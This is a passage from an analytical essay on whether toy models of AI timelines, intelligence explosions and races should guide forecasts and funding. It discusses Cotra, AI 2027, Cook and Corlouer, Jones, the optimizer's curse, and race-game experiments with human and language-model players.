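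The reader is right that Cotra could have reached a different answer, because she set the probabilities of the six biological comparisons, the limits on algorithmic progress and the spending path largely by judgment. But that doesn't show that anyone adjusted the result, and the reader conceded that the theory is worryingly hard to test. Whatever her motives, anyone deciding how much weight to give the model needs to know how far its answer could have differed from what she already believed. With so many inputs set by judgment, it probably couldn't have stayed far from her beliefs for long.

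A similar discussion followed titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Oliver Habryka, who had seen many drafts of the story, wrote that almost no one involved had changed their beliefs much because of the curve-fitting. He compared the curve-fitting to a rough calculation a writer makes to check that an idea isn't crazy. He argued that people forecasting something so complicated use a mental model that covers far more cases than a formal one could.

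Kokotajlo checked his recollection with Lifland and replied that this was partly right but understated the models' role. The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, based on arguments about training AI agents and a very crude early version of the model. Later modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team kept the original date because rewriting the story would have taken a lot of time and changed few of its implications, but they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. So the model did influence its makers, though it moved Kokotajlo's median by at most about a year. Building the model also took only about 5% as much effort as writing the story.

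Restating a judgment as a formula can still improve it, as it did for the Illinois judges, whose formula averaged out the inconsistencies in a large number of predictions. A model of a single future event can't average out its author's mistakes this way because it isn't based on many predictions, though it can reveal conflicts among the author's beliefs.

### What correlation does to weight

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. With J and M again standing for the error variances of the judgment and the model, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the model's best share becomes

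w = (J − ρ√(JM)) / (J + M − 2ρ√(JM)).

Suppose a forecaster estimates by judgment that a milestone is 10 years away, with a standard error of 5 years. The forecaster's model is nearly as accurate, with a standard error of 6 years, and gives an estimate of 4 years.

| Correlation of errors | Model's best share | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
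| 0.3 | 37% | 7.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.7 | 21% | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.8 | 8% | 9.5 years | 5.0 years |

If the model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the forecaster's, the model should move the forecast by only half a year, and it removes almost none of the uncertainty, even though it is nearly as accurate as the forecaster. Nobody has measured this correlation for a real AI model, but it could well be that high when the same person chooses the model's inputs and makes the forecast. Someone who underestimates AI progress will tend to enter a low rate of algorithmic improvement and a high requirement, and will also tend to forecast a late date.

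Readers can make matters worse by counting a model twice. Suppose the forecaster gives the model 40% of the weight and announces a forecast of 7.6 years. If a reader mistakes this for pure judgment and gives the model another 40%, the result is 6.2 years. The model now has 64% of the weight, which neither intended. Readers risk doing this with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because the medians its members announce already take their model's output into account.

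Experts aren't independent either. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. If the errors of equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of 0.7, three forecasters provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and even a very large panel provides no more than about 1.4 would.

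A model should be less correlated with its author's own judgment if other people choose the inputs without seeing the result, or if measurements replace guesses. *AI 2027* asked outside forecasters to estimate the parameters of its timelines model, which probably helped. But it didn't specifically ask them to question the model's structure, and nobody who saw the model before publication raised the objections that titotal later made.

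## Should toy models set budgets?

A toy model might improve a budget even if it forecasts no better than its author. A funder who refuses to use one still has to divide the money, and will usually fall back on habit, such as repeating last year's shares. Those shares also depend on assumptions about how much good an extra dollar would do in each place, but people can't challenge these assumptions because nobody has written them down.

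Moderate modeling errors also do little harm to budget allocations. Suppose a funder divides $100 million between two programs, A and B. Each program's value grows with the square root of its funding, and A does twice as much good as B at any given funding level. The best split gives A $80 million, while an even split loses 5% of the achievable value. A model that wrongly estimates that A does three times as much good would give it $90 million, which loses only 1%. Any estimate between one and seven times beats the even split. But an estimate of 20 times loses 8%, which is worse than splitting the money evenly without a model. The case for letting toy models guide AI budgets therefore depends on how large their errors are.

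### When to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The invested money earns a return, but AGI may arrive before it does any good.

Let M be money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence, and let x and y be yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred values, the yearly changes are

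M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The exponents on x and y express diminishing returns, so doubling research spending produces only 23% more new research. Influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years, and c falls over time as more groups compete for it. R and I together determine how prepared the world is, and the probability Q that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of that preparedness. The funder chooses x and y to maximize

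U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) describes when AGI is likely to arrive and the 2% discount allows for other catastrophes.

The table shows the average share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cells contain ranges because different passages of the paper give different figures.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
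|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3% a year and concluded that they should spend faster. The optimal rate rises with the discount rate and falls if investments grow more slowly. It also depends on the funder's wealth. A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the S-curve, where preparedness helps most, while a poor one saves until it can get there.

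The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote of the estimates, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." A month after publication, Cook varied nearly all of them at random and found that the best fixed rate overall was 4–6% a year, still above 3% but far below 35%. An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never gave an optimal rate above 5% a year, even with short timelines.

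One of the model's inputs soon proved wrong. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion of starting capital, about an eighth of the $32.3 billion they attributed to the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. That total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. Without his fortune, the community's wealth had grown by about 6 or 7% a year since 2015, not the 20% they assumed. They had tested 5% growth as a "highly pessimistic" case and found that the optimal spending rate fell but stayed above the actual rate.

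The conclusion that funders were spending too slowly also depends on the 3% figure. Cook and Corlouer divided Open Philanthropy's $80 million of AI spending in 2021 by one sixth of its capital, assuming that at least a sixth was meant for AI. If the true share was a twelfth, the foundation was already spending more than 5% a year, within the range Cook later found best.

Their timelines look different now. In October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2040, the middle column of the table. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, earlier than any of the columns, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had given 2050 for AGI that spring. These milestones differ, but choosing between such dates has large consequences. A fund that earned 8.5% a year and spent 3% a year since 2022 would now have about a quarter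 more money than it started with. If it had spent 30% a year, it would have less than half of its starting money. The fund spending 3% would have most of its money unspent if AGI arrived next year, and the one spending 30% would have little left for the decades after 2030 if AGI took until 2050.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of safety research that other people pay for. If companies and universities do a great deal of it, the funder's own schedule hardly matters.

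### How much to spend

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of a software intelligence explosion, asked a broader question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(x). If V is the value of the life that would follow and β discounts the future, the person maximizes

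u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

At the best x, the last dollar is worth as much spent on safety as on consumption, so

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers plausible, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

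In the full model, the optimal share is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing. The model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

| Assumption | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
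| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal share, as in the fourth row, because less money is then needed to remove most of the removable risk. All these shares are well above zero, but in Jones's equation the optimal share falls steeply for inputs just beyond these. With the other inputs at their baseline, it is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, or when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Jones also drew the inputs at random ten million times. The optimal share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the draws, but it was zero in a third of them.

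Effectiveness is the hardest input to justify because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes. It also explains why the full model gives 15.8% when the quick calculation gave 1.8%, since η is 0.275 at the full model's optimum instead of 0.01. The zeros also depend on the structural assumption that even the first dollar has only limited power to reduce risk. If a 1% increase in spending always cut the risk by the same percentage, the optimal share could be small but never zero.

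One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. By Cook and Corlouer's count, Open Philanthropy had given $243.5 million to reduce AI risk in the seven years to 2022. So unless the right answer is close to zero, Jones's model implies spending far more than philanthropists did. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Neither argument shows which projects a government should fund. Cook and Corlouer observed that AI safety funders already had too few large projects with high returns and too few people to vet projects.

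### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky raised a general objection to such calculations while at GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one even if it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Before seeing any estimate, a donor already has a prior, a view about how much good such actions usually do. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and variance P, and the estimate X has error variance E. If both follow normal distributions, the best adjusted value is

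X × P / (P + E).

This is the weight formula again, with the prior in place of the expert's judgment. If P is 1, X is 10 and the estimate's standard error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the standard error is 10 instead, the adjusted value is about 0.1.

Extravagant claims tend to have errors as large as the claims themselves. The adjusted value of a claim of X units is then X/(X² + 1), which gets smaller as the claim grows. A claim of a million units of good becomes worth about a millionth of a unit. Many people instead discount such claims by the chance that they are wrong, but even a 99.99% chance of being wrong leaves 100 units, a hundred million times as much.

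In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior but said the normal distribution is the wrong shape for such extreme cases. A normal prior makes enormous effects practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. A prior that gives them more probability would reduce large estimates less. This disagreement matters for AI because some donors argue that preventing extinction is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost. Jones's calculation avoids most of the problem by counting only people alive today.

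Shrinkage is therefore also a model with doubtful inputs. Another commenter, David Barry, started with an estimate of $100 per life saved for an intervention assumed to be in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. The website BeerAdvocate, which shrinks beer ratings by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer, gave no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky accepts that priors are hard to justify and usually prefers to adjust by intuition, which gives critics even less to check.

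A defender of Jones's model can also point out that shrinkage never reverses the direction of the advice, because the adjusted value always lies between the prior and the estimate. Suppose a government thinks 0.1% of GDP is about right, give or take a factor of ten, and considers Jones's 8.1% uncertain by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the model gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the adjusted share is 0.24% of GDP. That is a small fraction of Jones's figure but more than double the government's initial one.

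### The chance that the argument is wrong

Karnofsky's correction usually makes an ambitious project look less valuable. The formula from *Probing the Improbable*, which adds the probability that an argument is unsound, can have the opposite effect on a budget because it raises very low estimates of risk. Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% in that case. The total is

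0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001001,

or about 0.1%. A funder who ignored the risk because of the model would be ignoring one a thousand times larger.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that its background theory is adequate, that its model applies the theory adequately, and that its calculations are correct. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, so Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in each simple calculation. Toy models of AI are short enough to check for calculation errors, so the theory and its application are more worrying. If the probabilities were 90% for the theory, 70% for its application and 98% for the calculations, the argument would have a 38% chance of being unsound.

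The correction can change a budget greatly. Suppose an expert argues that the extinction risk from AI is 0.1%, a level at which optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is 0.59%, and the model's optimal spending rises to about 10% of GDP. All of that spending depends on two guesses, the chance that the expert is wrong and the size of the risk if so.

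### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

A different problem arises when a funder estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the highest is probably high partly because of a lucky error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the funder should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that much.

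The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A reader noticed a mistake in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in a correction to their paper.

| True gap between options | Disappointment, 2006 figure | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
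| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The qualitative result still held, but most of the 2006 figures were less than half the corrected ones. The curse also affects optimal spending schedules. In the medium-difficulty case with a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer calculated that their schedule was 15% better than spending a constant 4% a year. They used the same model to choose the schedule and to calculate the 15%, so a funder should expect a smaller gain.

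The optimizer's curse does the most damage when some estimates are much rougher than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulates a choice between 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied group and 200 for the speculative group. A funder who picked the charity with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Picking only from the well-studied group saved nearly twice as many lives.

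Shrinkage solves the problem in the simulation. When the formula multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the funder picks from the better group 75% of the time. A ranking of several options can reverse after shrinkage, unlike advice to spend more or less on one option.

AI safety work looks like the speculative group, since nobody can run trials of preventing an AI catastrophe. But the factor depends on the spread of true effects as well as the spread of errors. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 lives, their factor would also be 0.8, and picking the highest estimate would often be right. Some AI projects may be enormously valuable and others harmful, so a wide spread of true effects is plausible, but no funder observes those effects well enough to measure it. As titotal warns, correcting for the curse with badly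 guessed spreads adds errors that could make matters worse.

### One chain of reasoning or several

Karnofsky later proposed a less formal remedy in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which describes two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinking means putting a best guess for each input into a single model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering several perspectives, such as a model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of each according to how robust it is.

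His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization likelier. The sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn to allow for various doubts. Those cuts shrink the space estimate 2,000 times as much, but the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. A cluster thinker would therefore treat Cook and Corlouer's model as a reason to spend somewhat faster on AI safety, whether its answer was 6% or 35%.

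Capping a model's influence protects a budget from one badly wrong input. That danger is serious when a small change in a guess can move Jones's answer from 7% to zero. However, a cap also holds back strange but correct arguments. Karnofsky admits that he initially resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including views about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He advises anyone who meets this resistance to make the argument less uncertain, because a larger conclusion won't help. For Jones's model, that means finding evidence of what safety spending achieves. Adding the value of future generations would raise the optimal share to 29.5% or more, but it wouldn't make the estimate more believable.

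### What funders say they do

GiveWell still publishes cost-effectiveness estimates and warns people not to take them literally. In a statement updated in September 2026, it describes them as simplified models that help it compare grants. It now estimates that one large cash-transfer program is three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. Giving people money is much easier to study than preventing an AI catastrophe, so a threefold error in a model of AI spending wouldn't be surprising.

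GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* discusses critics including Noah Haber, who recommended basing decisions on a low value from each estimate's range, such as the 20th percentile, to counter the optimizer's curse. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, partly because doing so is so difficult, but it does discount weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

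Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, uses models at two levels. *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that the foundation first divides money among causes according to their potential impact, then looks for the grants with the highest expected impact per dollar within each cause. The foundation calls its estimates "never exact", and it won't put all its money into the worldview with the highest expected value, because choosing one would require judgments it can't make with confidence. Rethink Priorities, which builds models to compare causes, also prefers diversification to concentration, and it calls its models "inevitably imperfect" in *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*.

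Coefficient Giving can check some of its models against GiveWell's. In 2022, it found that its methods rated the same grants 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's did, and it repeated the comparison with new grants in 2025. An 18% difference would do almost no harm in the two-program example. The published models of AI safety spending differ far more, with optimal spending rates ranging from below 5% of capital a year to 35%.

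Funders can also raise AI budgets without such a model. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, confirmed "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Cook and Corlouer's model also supported larger budgets, but an increase across every category is poor evidence that a model of AI timelines caused it.

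## Is generating hypotheses their proper job?

A funder who won't base a budget on a toy model can still use one to decide what to investigate. On this middle view, a good model shows how a mechanism could work and what would have to be true for it to matter. Researchers then measure those things, and nobody should act on the model's numbers until they have.

Economics offers a precedent. Rodrik, in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), says economists rarely reject models, although they often say that they test them and discard the ones that fail. Social conditions vary so much that a model that fails in one place may work well in another. Economists therefore build up a library of models, and the skill lies in choosing one that fits the case.

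To choose between models, an economist checks each one's critical assumptions, meaning those that would change the conclusion if they were false. A Cato Institute review of Rodrik's book *Economics Rules* gives the minimum wage as an example. A minimum wage reduces employment if employers have to take the going wage as given, but it may increase employment if they can influence wages. Economists who disagree about the policy can therefore study how much power employers have over wages. Race models allow the same approach. Whether openness between rivals is dangerous depends partly on whether companies can see and respond to each other's moves, which researchers could find out by studying companies.

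AI forecasting gives this view some support. The date Cotra forecast in 2020 now looks too late, but later modelers kept her central quantity, effective compute. A reader of Alexander's retrospective on her model argued that most of the value lies in raising good questions rather than giving well-calibrated answers. The reader thought that inventing the concept of AGI was worth more than almost any estimate of its date, and that people before the Industrial Revolution would have done better to ask which industries would benefit first than to guess when it would happen.

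### Playing the race with people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned a race model into a game for paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run a company and choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also earns more each round. Against a safe rival, it earns 2.4 units while Safe earns 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2 while Safe earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

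The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Only a winner can then suffer a setback, which makes it lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

For players who make the same choice in every round, these rules give the following expected earnings.

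| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, a player does best by matching the rival, and both get their highest payoff if both stay safe.

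Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: players would be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general appetite for risk would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. Domingos and Han added the 10% version afterwards, and players in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often, at 64%.

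Domingos and Han also built a model of the game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. More profitable strategies spread through a simulated population. With its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. They could reproduce the general human pattern only with settings chosen to fit the data, and under those settings profits have much less influence on which strategies spread.

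A regulator who took the model literally would expect that raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% would end almost all unsafe development. The human players didn't react to the increase at all, which is a good reason to test such a model before acting on it.

The experiment also suggested an effect it was not designed to test. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move, and the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had done so. Models in which firms respond to each other's moves can represent this effect, unlike one-shot models such as *Racing to the Precipice*.

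The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the models' 420 sequences of play with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how the rate changed with the maximum risk for four of the models, with 20 simulated players at each level.

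| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of them follows the theory. Claude Opus 5 came closer in one respect, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it mostly stayed safe at 60% too. That departs from the theory, but both players score more than twice as much this way as when both are reckless.

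GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans but didn't play like them. The rival's last move was by far the most useful predictor of a person's next choice, but one of the least useful predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns. The human players produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive in the instructions as risk-loving instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. An AI can therefore make plausible moves in a game it can't follow, and researchers who use language models as cheap substitutes for people need to check for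 this first.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about how often real companies or states would cut corners. The volunteers played for a few pounds, with no regulators, courts, colleagues or customers. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas the catastrophes in most AI race models hurt everyone. Laboratory games can still show that a general claim about behavior is too strong, such as the claim that raising the penalty for recklessness reliably makes competitors careful. They can also suggest what to look for outside the laboratory, in this case whether companies relax their safety rules soon after a rival does. A game with a shared disaster, or with some players who face no rival, would be a better test of the race models.

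### Measuring what the growth models depend on

In the growth models, an explosion depends on whether returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and on whether a shortage of chips would hold research back. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill proposed testing the second condition directly. One test would be to give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would be to check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

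Their own result depends heavily on the answer. They estimated that 1% more computing power raises research input by about 0.67%. If labor can only partly make up for missing chips, in the way economists usually assume, the return to extra AI researchers is a third of the usual estimate. For language models, the return then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

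The question is still open. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues called the evidence on computing power mixed, and found no direct evidence on delays from slow steps such as training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labor, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks, depending on how well other inputs can replace each one. To estimate this, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Companies seldom publish such figures, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report key indicators in a standard form.

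Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something close to the missing quantity, which is how much computing power good experimental design can save. They set eight AI research problems and allowed 40 hours on one high-end chip for each attempt. The AIs and human experts being tested only planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder ran the experiments for everyone. An AI gets a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40.

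Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models against 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt versus $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they compared final scores instead, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration. The two results are compatible because extra computing time late in an attempt usually adds little to the score, so an AI that ends only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier.

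The choice between these measures matters when the result goes into a growth model. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of an explosion driven by better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend measured on one chip, with quick and clear scoring, also holds for the huge parallel experiments at AI companies. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

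Growth models also require an estimate of how much AI already speeds up the people who use it. The slowdown that METR found with early-2025 tools is now out of date, and METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculates an average speed-up of 6% from those data, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most.

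People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such impressions had been from measurements before. The survey was about value and the trial measured time, so the figures needn't match, but a modeler still has little evidence for choosing between 1.06 and 2. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the cleanest kind of experiment will become harder to run.

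### What the hypothesis view leaves out

Researchers tend to test the hypotheses that someone has modeled, and modelers prefer what they can easily write down. As a student, Rodrik complained that economists disregarded whatever was hard to quantify. He writes that the leading macroeconomic models handled failures in financial markets poorly and were largely irrelevant once the financial crisis struck. Most growth models have a similar gap, because they describe AI systems becoming more numerous but not smarter. Ho and Whitfill suggest that people favored theory partly because it suited their skills or cost less than experiments.

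A defender can reply that anyone may add to the library, and that gaps are easier to see in a written model than in a hunch. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's proposal noticed one and asked why nobody was studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as difficulty generalizing or learning continuously. The commenter offered no equation, and the defender's reply works only if funders take such questions as seriously as those that come with a model.

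People also tend to take "this could happen" to mean "this will probably happen". Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism is possible, and a 10% chance that it operates if it is possible. The overall probability that it operates is 5%. A model that proves the mechanism possible should raise this to 10%, and further proofs that it is possible should add nothing. Domingos and Han suggested that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment couldn't show what reducing it would do, because all their players faced the same competition.

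Rodrik's remedy is "model commentary", an idea he borrows from the philosopher Uskali Mäki. Each model should come with an explanation of its purpose, its audience and the ways in which it needs to resemble the world. Rodrik admits that economists rarely provide one. He says they sometimes keep their doubts about trade to themselves to avoid helping their opponents. AI researchers who think a catastrophe is near have a similar motive.

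The hardest problem for the middle view is timing. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare for an intelligence explosion in advance because it would outpace normal policymaking. Some of the tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, and nobody can run a race to superintelligence as an experiment. Even completed tests may not settle which model to use. Rodrik accepts that checking assumptions can leave several candidate models, though he thinks the models still help people agree on where they differ.

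Supporters can answer that an untested hypothesis is enough to justify cheap or reversible steps, such as reporting rules and emergency plans. But someone still has to decide which measurements to pay for first. In Tadepalli's growth model, learning the rate of efficiency progress would reduce uncertainty about an explosion far more than learning any other input. A funder who studies that rate first for this reason is using a toy model to allocate money, which the strict version of the view rules out. A looser version would let models guide research spending but not larger commitments. This is easier to defend because, if the model is wrong, the funder has only paid for a study that mattered less than expected.

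## Is a poor model better than none when a decision cannot wait?

Some decisions can't wait for better measurements. A student offered a place at law school has to accept or decline within weeks, even if it is still unclear when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone in that position has to decide whether a weak model is worth consulting.

titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) ends with advice for such people. titotal considers toy models a useful intellectual exercise but objects to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A physicist generally wants strong conceptual reasons for a model, or a good fit to existing data, before acting on its predictions, and titotal thought the *AI 2027* timelines model had neither. titotal declined to offer another forecast, expecting it to be just as shaky. The advice was to look for plans that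 are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

Lifland replied, also on Kokotajlo's behalf, that theirs was the least bad model available, and challenged others to do better. In their longer reply later that year, they argued that the alternative to modeling is intuition alone, and that using both is better. They had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. They compared their project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can leave the players better prepared for a war even though they can't predict one. That comparison supports writing scenarios more than giving a date, because officers can prepare for an invasion without knowing when it will happen.

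Lifland added that nobody can avoid relying on some view of timelines. A student who ignores AGI when choosing law school is in effect assuming that it is far away.

Ben West, a commenter, asked which less shoddy models people should base their decisions on instead. Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, pointed out that a critic can show a model is faulty without offering a replacement. The student still has to choose, though. A third commenter, JWS, took West to imply that a shoddy model is always better than none, and offered two counterexamples from economics. West later explained, much as Epstein does, that intuition is also a kind of model and deserves no special status.

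### Soviet growth and public debt

In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster. He expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States as early as 1984 or perhaps as late as 1997 (Alex Tabarrok, *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, Marginal Revolution, 2010). By 1980 he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012, and he never acknowledged that the earlier forecast had failed.

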